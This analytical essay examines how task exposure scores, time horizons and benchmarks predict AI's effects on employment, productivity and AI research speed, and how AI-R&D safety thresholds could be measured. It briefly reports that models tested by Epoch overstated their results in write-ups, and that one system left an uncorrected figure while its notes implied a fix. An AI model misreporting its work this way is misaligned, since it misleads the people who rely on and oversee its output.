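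How exposure is spread across a job's tasks may also matter. Autor and Thompson point to a model by Hampole and colleagues in which workers shift their effort from exposed tasks to less exposed ones. Suppose AI saves 30% of the time in each of two jobs. In the first, it fully does three of ten equally long tasks, and the worker can spend the saved time on the other seven. In the second, it cuts the time for every task by 30%, so the worker has no unexposed task to move to. Average exposure is the same in both jobs, but the first worker is more likely to become more valuable.

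### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on employment since ChatGPT's release comes from payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) sorted occupations into fifths by their exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

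Exposure predicted much less for experienced workers, who had no gap comparable to the one among young workers. The gap among the young came from employers hiring fewer people, not from more people leaving. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by 4%, compared with 6% overall, and base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs.

How people used AI also predicted employment better than how much they used it. The Anthropic Economic Index matches people's requests to Claude with O*NET tasks and estimates how often users hand a task over (automation) and how often they work on it with Claude (augmentation). Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations by automation, augmentation and total use. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation, while augmentation and total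 use had no statistically significant effect. For workers over 40, more augmentation went with slightly higher employment. The Index covers one company's products, and Claude classifies the requests, but the result suggests that an exposure score loses useful information when it combines automation with augmentation.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, because exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. The table shows how much further behind employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the most exposed fifth of jobs than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for some of these differences.

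| Occupations compared after allowing for | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 4 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | 4 |
| Remote work | 15 | 5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 | 5 |
| All three | 8 | 6 |

Iscenko and Millet (2026) dispute that AI caused the decline in hiring. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and could have reduced hiring in the same occupations. The table gives little support to that explanation, but the measure of sensitivity to interest rates relies mostly on industries that make goods and may miss effects on office work.

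Education is a bigger problem. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the 9-point figure is closer to AI's effect. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn in college. In that case, comparing only occupations with similar levels of education hides part of AI's effect, and the 18-point figure is closer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap for 2022 to 2024 was 13 points in these payroll records but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, where the confidence interval included zero.

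More recent national data do show a decline. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the government's monthly labor force survey. They split O*NET's tasks into 99,157 smaller ones and had language models rate them for successive stages of AI, from before chatbots to agents. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each 12-point rise in an occupation's exposure on a 100-point scale. Total employment did not fall. The same method found no such pattern for 2017 to 2022, which is evidence that the decline did not continue an earlier trend. Adjusting for remote work removed up to half of the decline.

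The decline came mostly from office and customer service jobs, and from young people without a college degree. Technical occupations contributed little, although AI's abilities had advanced most there and a reader of AI benchmarks would have expected the decline there. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, also found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in summer 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

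The pattern in France resembles the American one. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent hires a year. Yet total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Fewer permanent contracts were also ending, which leaves fewer vacancies to fill. Remote work is hard to rule out as an explanation here as well, since Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate.

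Denmark is an exception. The studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed in 2025 found effects there of less than 1%. Across these countries, exposure scores have predicted fairly well where firms hire fewer young people, but they have predicted total employment poorly.

### From task savings to the whole economy

Economists also use task measures to forecast productivity. A common method relies on Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For small improvements in an efficient economy, they can multiply the saving on each task by the task's share of total costs and add up the results:

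$$\text{productivity gain}\approx\sum_i s_i\,c_i$$

Here *s* is a task's share of costs and *c* is the fraction by which its cost falls. If AI makes a task 10% cheaper and the task accounts for 20% of costs, productivity rises by about 2%. The formula is a weighted sum, like an exposure score, but it uses money saved instead of a judgment about what AI could do.

Acemoglu applied this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He counted about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, assumed that firms would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, and put the average cost saving at about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade. His inputs came from early exposure scores and experiments with early chatbots, so they are a weak basis for estimating what current systems could save.

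The theorem is exact only for very small changes. For large ones, the result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table gives the productivity gain from a task that makes up 20% of costs, assuming firms can move the savings to the other tasks.

| Fall in the task's cost | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| 90% | 58% | 34% | 22% |

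Ignoring complementarity between tasks causes larger errors as AI improves. While AI saves little, economists can safely add up the savings from each task, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks hardly matters. But if AI makes a task ten times cheaper, the gain is more than twice as large at an elasticity of 1 as at zero.

Failures can matter even more. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it, and $50 when a person requests and checks AI's work. If AI succeeds 60% of the time and a person redoes the rest, the average cost is $50 plus 40% of $100, or $90. The saving is 10%, not 50%, so with an elasticity of 0.5, the economy's gain drops from 13% to about 2%. Multiplying the 50% saving by the 60% success rate would give 30%, but this is far too high because it ignores the money spent on failed attempts.

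Adjusting for either failures or complementarity likewise cut Anthropic's January 2026 estimates roughly in half. These are forecasts for a decade, so productivity figures from 2026 can't confirm or refute them. They could also be too low, because adding up gains on existing tasks leaves out new products and any speedup in scientific research.

Evidence from firms suggests that productivity gains on individual tasks have been slow to raise firms' overall productivity. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials, but smaller ones in the field. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that only 31% of those using generative AI had seen any productivity gains, though firms expected more over the next three years. Gains may have come sooner in computer programming, where Insee (2026), the French statistics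 office, reports that employment fell over two years in both France and the United States while the value of the industry's output rose.

### Why might exposure scores predict so little?

Inaccurate scores are the simplest explanation, but better scores alone would probably not show a large effect on total employment. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three newer models applied the rules from *GPTs are GPTs*, and the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The models' scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Random errors like these would make a real relationship look weaker. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other exposure measures and found similar results each time, with a decline for young workers and little difference for older ones.

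It may also be too early to tell. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a French Treasury paper, concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect because too little time has passed and firms still use AI modestly. Two-thirds of the French firms in Genre and Parpais's survey used generative AI, but mainly in support functions, and reorganizing work around it takes longer than buying it. If task measures have predicted weakly mainly because the effects are delayed, those effects should grow, and so far they have. Dominski and colleagues found a decline among young workers of 3% to 5% over the three-year periods ending in 2025 and 8% over the periods ending in 2026. Firms can also stop hiring long before they lay anyone off, so a gap may still appear among older workers, who have shown none so far.

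Growing demand could keep employment up even if the scores were perfect and every firm used AI. In the interview *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* (Singh, 2026), Klein Teeselink says economists know little about which jobs have demand that would rise enough when prices fall.

Some employers may be seeing such growth. Banque de France (2026) reports that in a euro-area survey, manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth, although growing firms may be quicker to buy AI. Demand can't explain the age gap by itself. Young and experienced workers in an occupation serve the same customers, so if only the young are faring worse, the two groups must differ in the tasks they do or in how firms hire them. Young workers may do more of the tasks that AI can take over, a difference that a single score for the whole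 occupation would hide.

Firms may also hire less because they expect AI to do the work later. Klein Teeselink thinks this could explain the hiring declines he found in a separate study of Britain. He and Carey found larger drops in job postings in countries with strict employment protection, where hiring someone is a bigger risk if the job might soon disappear. If so, exposure scores could predict hiring correctly even where AI had not yet taken over any tasks.

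## Does the critique still apply as AI takes on whole projects?

AI can already do much longer pieces of work than the tasks in the early exposure studies. As tasks get longer, the objection that task scores ignore how work fits together gets weaker. For example, to write a program that would take a person a week, an AI system has to choose a design, build on it, and detect when its earlier code breaks something it adds later.

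A long task therefore includes some of the multiplication in Kremer's model. Suppose a 40-hour task has 40 one-hour pieces and fails if any piece fails. A system that completes the task half the time must get each piece right about 98.3% of the time. For a ten-hour task, 93.3% is enough. So, under these assumptions, when a system's time horizon grows from ten hours to 40, its failure rate on each piece falls by about three-quarters. Real systems can go back and fix mistakes, and their failures are less evenly spread than this example assumes.

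### Is a year-long project just many shorter ones?

Cotra argues that work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on everything before it. A day's work on a simple browser game has parts, but they keep affecting each other. A month-long project is fairly easy to divide, and people almost always split a project that takes years into milestones for different members of a team.

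If so, AI might be able to do a year-long project without a one-year time horizon. Once it could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some AI agents could divide up the project while others did the pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because teams also rely on a shared understanding that isn't in the written plan. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. She still expects the approach to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, since AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do.

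That possibility also weakens the argument from bundling. In the earlier example, the analyst needed three hours to brief AI and study its results, but that work would protect her job only until AI could advise the client too. AI also doesn't have to divide the work the way people do. Employers design jobs around what one person can learn and can get done in a week, and a group of AI agents with access to the same files has different limits.

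Cautious forecasters have also done badly. In January 2026, Cotra gave only a 20% chance that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. In March she guessed it would exceed 100 hours. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon for software tasks with easily checked results at between a month and several years as of March 1, though much lower at 90% reliability.

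### What a long task still leaves out

Economists can reply that a long task with a clear goal and a test of success is not a job. A data scientist might spend a month building a model that predicts which customers will leave, and a benchmark could score the model on last year's records. Her job also includes deciding whether the predictions are worth having, persuading the sales team to use them, and taking responsibility if the company gives discounts to thousands of customers who would have stayed anyway.

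Anthropic's account of its own work, *When AI builds itself*, supports the point about goals. It reports that Claude can find a way to solve an underspecified engineering problem and can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. But people still supply the goals, and Claude remains much worse than they are at choosing them.

This reply applies to fewer cases as tasks get longer, because one person's goal is often a step in someone else's project. A junior researcher's goal might be to test an idea that a senior researcher chose as part of a larger project. A system that can do the larger project has to choose the smaller goals itself. But a client or a court may still want a person to be responsible for a result, whether it took an hour or a year to produce.

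### AI research as a test case

AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research. They have the best systems, understand how those systems work, and face few rules requiring a person to sign off on an experiment. If AI systems that can complete long tasks can also easily take over whole jobs, they should do so first in research jobs at these companies.

So far, AI has fallen short when given a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. Both models overstated their results in their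 write-ups. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Scored on a list of tasks, the agents would still have received credit for most of the work. Two questions are a very small sample, and one group's standards may be unusual, but the result resembles what happened when Epoch's staff graded AI on their own work.

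Yet METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

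The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR has two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

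METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment for the work and was free to publish its main conclusions, which makes them more credible than a company's description of itself, but readers still have to take them largely on trust.

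### How can progress double if AI can't do the research?

METR measured how fast people and AI make progress together, while Epoch and Kirgis et al. tested what AI could do alone. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. A company can still go much faster if AI does the programming and people decide what to program.

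Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) used this figure to estimate how much faster research was going overall. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI gave them no help with anything else, then calculated the speedup at different elasticities of substitution between code and the rest of research.

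| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.1 times |

The last column barely changes, because the amount of code people choose to write already reflects how useful it is to them. When code and other work are strong complements, people will write eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast, and coding that fast leaves them nearly all their time for everything else.

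The same calculation limits how severe the bottleneck can be. With an elasticity of zero, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, since researchers could at most double the time they spend on the other half of their work. Kwa thinks it implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time on code, and concludes that the elasticity is probably at least 0.5, which means that research at Anthropic has weak links but not strict ones.

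Lines of code are a crude measure because AI may write more of them for the same result, and people may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a version of Kwa's model in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code gives an increase of only 1.8 to 2.1 times, compared with his central estimate of about 2.5.

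A 2.5-fold increase in each researcher's output would not double the company's progress, because research also needs computing power. On one set of assumptions that Kwa cites, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a much higher number:

1. AI systems improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total.
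2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more, perhaps ten times in all.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's figure. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's first trial with programmers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

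Neither estimate requires AI to do one researcher's whole job. The economists' critique is a good reason not to infer from long time horizons that AI can replace a research team. But it can mislead people who agree with it, because a team can make far more progress if AI enormously speeds up half of its work, even if every member keeps their job.

### From task length to an intelligence explosion

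Faster research produces better AI, which can speed up research again. METR (2026) noted in July that some people call any such feedback recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for feedback above a certain strength. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when the feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without additional computing power or human researchers.

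Tadepalli's model depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, and derives the growth of that share from METR's time horizons. This requires an assumption about how long research tasks are. If their lengths follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few tasks are extremely long, the share of tasks AI can't do falls by the same proportion each time the horizon doubles. With an exponent of 0.5, chosen only for illustration, that share would fall from 50% to 35% after one doubling and to 25% after two.

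The tasks are complements, so the ones left to people limit the total. If *α* is the share of tasks AI can do, σ the elasticity of substitution and *L* the number of researchers, then even unlimited AI labor can't raise research output above

$$\bar R=L\,(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

The table uses the model, with Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, to show research output as a multiple of what the researchers could produce without AI.

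| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor worth 10 times the human staff | AI labor worth 1,000 times the human staff | Unlimited AI labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 52 | 62 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 | 366 |

In the top row, a hundredfold increase in AI labor achieves little because people still do half the tasks. Raising AI's share of tasks from 80% to 90% also achieves little in the column for ten times the staff, because there is too little AI labor for the tasks. An intelligence explosion therefore requires AI to become both more capable and cheaper to run, fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

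Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return that must be greater than one. A return of two on capability would mean that each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles the ceiling in the formula twice. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, so it usually limited progress more than task length did, which makes time horizons the less important measure for forecasters to track.

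These results assume that handing work between people and AI takes no time or effort, and that researchers can move freely to whatever AI can't do and are equally good at all of it. They also assume that a longer horizon on METR's tasks, which mostly have clear goals, means AI can do a correspondingly larger share of all research, including deciding what to study. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments require, which Cotra treats as half of what it takes to find better algorithms.

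The elasticity matters less to the main condition than one might expect. Lowering it from 0.61 to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, with the rest of the calibration unchanged, would reduce the return on capability from 3.45 to about 1.9, which is still above one.

A task that AI never learns to do would matter more. Suppose people always had to do 5% of research tasks, such as choosing goals. Acceleration would eventually stop, but under the formula, the ceiling on output would be about 2,200 times the human-only level with an elasticity of 0.61, and 72 times with an elasticity of 0.3. These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, but they do mean that a permanent bottleneck could still allow an enormous speedup before acceleration stops.

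### What should a safety threshold measure?

AI companies set capability thresholds to decide when a system needs stronger precautions, and Anthropic's have moved away from tasks. According to Anthropic (2026), an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy had a benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours". In March 2025 the company split its thresholds for AI research into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026 it found the first level hard to rule out without relying on subjective judgments.

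Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's current policy can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace the company's entire research staff, including engineers, at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the overall pace of progress, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic specifies that this means progress in AI capabilities, not researcher productivity.

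| Threshold | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| AI can do a list of tasks, or tasks of a certain length | Gains from work that isn't on the list, or from people finishing what AI started |
| AI can replace the whole research staff | A large speedup while people still do a few essential tasks |
| AI doubles the pace of progress | Growing automation that hasn't yet raised the pace, or a speedup too recent to measure |

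A model can also cross a task threshold too early. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, well beyond the old range of two to eight hours. Yet in April, Anthropic said its acceleration was "well short" of a doubling caused by AI and was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. Task thresholds do have the advantage that evaluators can test a particular model against them before release.

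Of the thresholds, replacement is the most likely to miss a speedup like Anthropic's own. In May, METR (2026) criticized the company's February risk report for overlooking substantial acceleration before full automation. If Anthropic had waited for a model that could do everything its researchers do, it could have at least doubled its pace without reaching the threshold.

The pace of progress captures partial automation however people and AI divide the work, which makes it the best of these measures for this risk. But if AI doubled the amount of research while each improvement became twice as hard to find, the pace would stay the same even though AI was contributing half of the research. Another weakness is that gains from more computing power don't count. Kwa calculates that if computing power grew eightfold while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, progress could be about five times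 as fast before the company reached the threshold.

A threshold based on the pace of AI progress also brings back the original problem with task scores, because it depends on the tasks in the index used to measure that pace, even if it lists none itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR's estimate rests on benchmarks and that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. If AI is improving twice as fast at those tasks but no faster at judgment, the pace of "overall" progress has not doubled.

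A change of pace is also hard to recognize while it is happening. If an index normally rises one point a month and each score could be off by two points, a doubled pace would put it only two points ahead after two months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic's private figures implied a speedup of 1.97, just short of two, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. METR's uncertainty range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

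Anthropic's policy deals with the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. But a threshold based on expectations is only as reliable as the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge them.

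Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One of these goals is to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for worrying behavior by people and AI systems. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30 the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. According to Anthropic, no model could yet replace its research staff.

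## What would a better measure record?

Closing the gaps in task scores can be expensive, but reporting them costs evaluators almost nothing.

### Saying what a score covers

*Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) asks benchmark designers to state what kind of work a test represents, the setting in which the AI did it, and the resulting product. It offers a list of 18 activities derived from O*NET, such as analysis, advising and record-keeping, for describing the kind of work. The setting includes the files and tools the AI had and what it was allowed to decide. The product is whatever a colleague would need to check or continue the work, which may be more than the answer.

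One GDPval task asks the AI, acting as a federal grants manager, to make a tool for assessing applicants' risk. Hua and colleagues conclude that the score is evidence about producing such a tool to a fixed specification. It isn't evidence about managing grants, because nobody used the tool to review an application or record a decision. Another benchmark, OfficeQA Pro, includes an inflation-adjusted calculation of American defense spending and checks only the final number. In a workplace, a manager would need to see the analyst's calculations to check that number.

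These descriptions take little effort to write and would discourage people from reading a score on one activity as a score for a whole occupation. But they add no new measurements, so readers who learn that a test supplied clean data still don't know how the AI would do with messy data.

### Recording more than length

A time horizon sorts tasks only by how long they take humans. Suppose an AI succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks with clear goals and 40% of those with vague goals. If 90% of a benchmark's two-hour tasks have clear goals, the AI's success rate on them would be 76%. In a job where half do, it would be 60%. If evaluators recorded how clear each task's goal was, an employer could recalculate the score for her own mix of work.

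Evaluators could also record how easily someone can check the result, how much help the AI received, and what the finished work is worth. For long tasks, the combined cost of human and AI labor is especially useful. Few programmers will now spend weeks on a project without AI, so it is getting harder to measure how long people take unaided. The combined cost can also include several people's time, reviews and hand-offs. However, this cost falls whenever AI gets cheaper, even if the task is no easier, so evaluators would have to hold prices fixed, as statisticians do when they measure real growth. A list of eight features is also much harder to grasp than a single time such as "two hours".

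In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measure a task's length in stages instead of minutes, and find the largest number of stages at which an AI agent still succeeds at a chosen rate. This avoids METR's problem that a task's length in minutes depends on who is timed. But the count leaves out how much the stages depend on each other, the feature that matters most in Kremer's model. Wang and colleagues found this dependence hard to estimate from task descriptions.

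### Testing a fairer sample of work

Wang and colleagues also compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labor market. They used GPT-5 to match about 10,000 sampled tasks to the fields and skills in O*NET. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Very few came from other fields where people work mostly on computers.

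| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks also concentrated on finding information and using computers, and seldom tested dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since designers favor tasks with simple instructions and easily checked answers. Adding more tasks doesn't necessarily broaden a benchmark's coverage. GDPval's 220 tasks touch 48% of the fields, while the 16,833 tasks in WorkArena, which tests the use of workplace software, touch 26%.

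A sample of tasks dominated by programming may suit someone forecasting AI research, but it is a poor guide for a labor ministry. Rebalancing the sample would only partly help the ministry. A task can count as management because it involves a manager's spreadsheet, even if it doesn't test whether AI can manage people. And a score that weighted every field properly would still add up separate tasks.

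*JobBench* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) selects tasks based on what workers want to hand over. It draws on a survey of more than 1,500 workers and contains 130 tasks in 35 occupations. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against source material, so their JobBench task involves cross-checking several years of water-quality data against official guidance. A GDPval task for reporters instead supplies the sources in one packet and requires a finished article.

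JobBench's grading also partly accounts for how parts of the work depend on each other. Each task has about 36 yes-or-no criteria, arranged in linked groups, and the AI gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. An AI that finds the right safety limit but compares it with the wrong year's data gets no credit for its conclusion. This is stricter than averaging the criteria but more forgiving than DAYJOB, where a single miss fails the whole task.

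Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% on the harder half of JobBench, the highest score of any system tested in spring 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% on the same half and 83% on GDPval, which grades work differently.

The way Li and colleagues selected tasks limits what even a perfect score would mean. They kept a task only if several AI attempts had together earned credit for more than 90% of its groups. This removes faulty tasks, but also work that no AI system can do yet. The tasks also leave out duties that workers would rather keep. Li and colleagues warn against using the scores to decide whether AI can replace workers.

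### Improving exposure scores

Nobody can test AI on every task in the economy, so researchers will still need exposure scores. Lund and colleagues review several ways to improve them, including combining scores from different studies. They cite Frank and colleagues, who found that five measures together explained about 30% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, though no single score predicted it well. Combining scores can cancel out random errors, but not errors that the scores share.

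Another approach adds information about the workers. Lund and colleagues cite research by Manning and others that measured how well people could cope with losing a job, based on their savings, skills, age and ability to move. Highly exposed workers tended to be better able to cope than average. A government that gave retraining money to the most exposed occupations could therefore miss the people who most needed it.

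Exposure scores also go out of date, because most of them rate what AI can do at the time. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, instead estimate which tasks developers could train AI to do through reinforcement learning. They had a language model rate 17,951 O*NET tasks. Tasks that need a human body, about 44% of the total, score zero. The model rates each of the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as whether developers can simulate the setting, how reliably someone can verify the result, and how soon feedback arrives. If the average of the eight ratings is $\bar S$, the task's score is

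$$R=\frac{\bar S-1}{9}\times 100$$

An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Across all occupations, these scores correlate at 0.91 with the main measure from *GPTs are GPTs*. Much of that agreement comes from physical work, which scores low on both measures. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out physical tasks, the correlation fell to 0.38. Power plant operators and air traffic controllers score high on the new index and low on the old one, because their work produces clear results and immediate feedback but little text. Chief executives score low on the new index and high on the old one.

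The index gives a reason to watch occupations that older scores miss, but it averages features that may each be essential. Tomei and Klein Teeselink write that training requires a setting developers can simulate. Yet a task with the lowest rating for simulation and perfect ratings for everything else would score 87.5 out of 100. The index could fix this by treating simulation as a requirement, as it already does for physical work. Nobody has yet checked the index against the tasks that firms automate.

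### Testing whole projects and teams

*Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (Lee, 2026) argues that many current measures use the wrong unit. They describe occupations, while AI does tasks and sequences of tasks, and firms reorganize whole teams. Lee proposes testing AI on realistic sequences of work, and also testing several AI agents that fill the roles in a team under a manager who checks their work. Experts in each occupation would decide what counts as acceptable work, and the results would include the kinds of errors, the supervision needed and the cost.

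*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whole sequences of work. Its 11 projects, which experts helped reconstruct from real work, include financial investigations, legal contracts and drug-safety reports. Each has 6 to 21 parts, and the AI has to build on its own earlier files while new documents and client comments arrive. The best of seven systems, Claude Opus 5, averaged 79.8 out of 100 on the parts but 65.0 on the finished packages. All seven scored 11 to 19 points lower on the packages than on the parts.

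In one project, new information showed that a payment amount was wrong. An AI system wrote the correct amount in its notes but left the old one in the schedule used for the calculations. Anyone who read only the notes would have thought the error had been fixed.

The drop in scores doesn't measure exactly how much is lost in combining the parts, because the packages had to meet extra criteria. The results also show why testing the whole sequence is better than multiplying the scores for its parts. In another project, Claude scored zero on the second part because it hadn't submitted a required workbook. Multiplying the scores would have given the package zero, but Claude noticed the omission during the third part, rebuilt the workbook, and finished with 84.1 for the package.

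### A report on one job and two AI systems

In a hypothetical example, an employer wants AI to do the work of a data scientist who answers questions about sales. The employer tests two systems and gets these results.

| Task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the question | 50% | 92% |
| Fetch the data | 95% | 92% |
| Clean the data | 95% | 92% |
| Analyze the data | 95% | 92% |
| Write the report | 95% | 92% |
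| Format the charts | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 85% | 85% |

Every task except formatting the charts is essential. The employer then gives each system 100 complete projects. The data scientist normally takes ten hours per project and earns $60 an hour, so a project costs $600 without AI. She writes the requests, checks the results, and does the whole project herself if the AI gets an essential task wrong.

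| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average task score | 85% | 85% |
| Lowest essential task | 50% | 92% |
| Projects with every essential task right | 41 of 100 | 66 of 100 |
| Her time writing requests, per project | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Her time checking results and fixing charts, per project | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Hand-offs per project | 6 | 2 |
| AI fee per project | $20 | $60 |
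| Average total cost per project | $554 | $354 |

System A costs a third as much as System B but saves only $46 a project, compared with $246 for System B. The data scientist's minutes already include the time spent on hand-offs, but the report also counts hand-offs separately because each one interrupts her and can delay the project overnight until an answer comes. A job would usually need more hand-offs if the tasks suited to AI were scattered through it.

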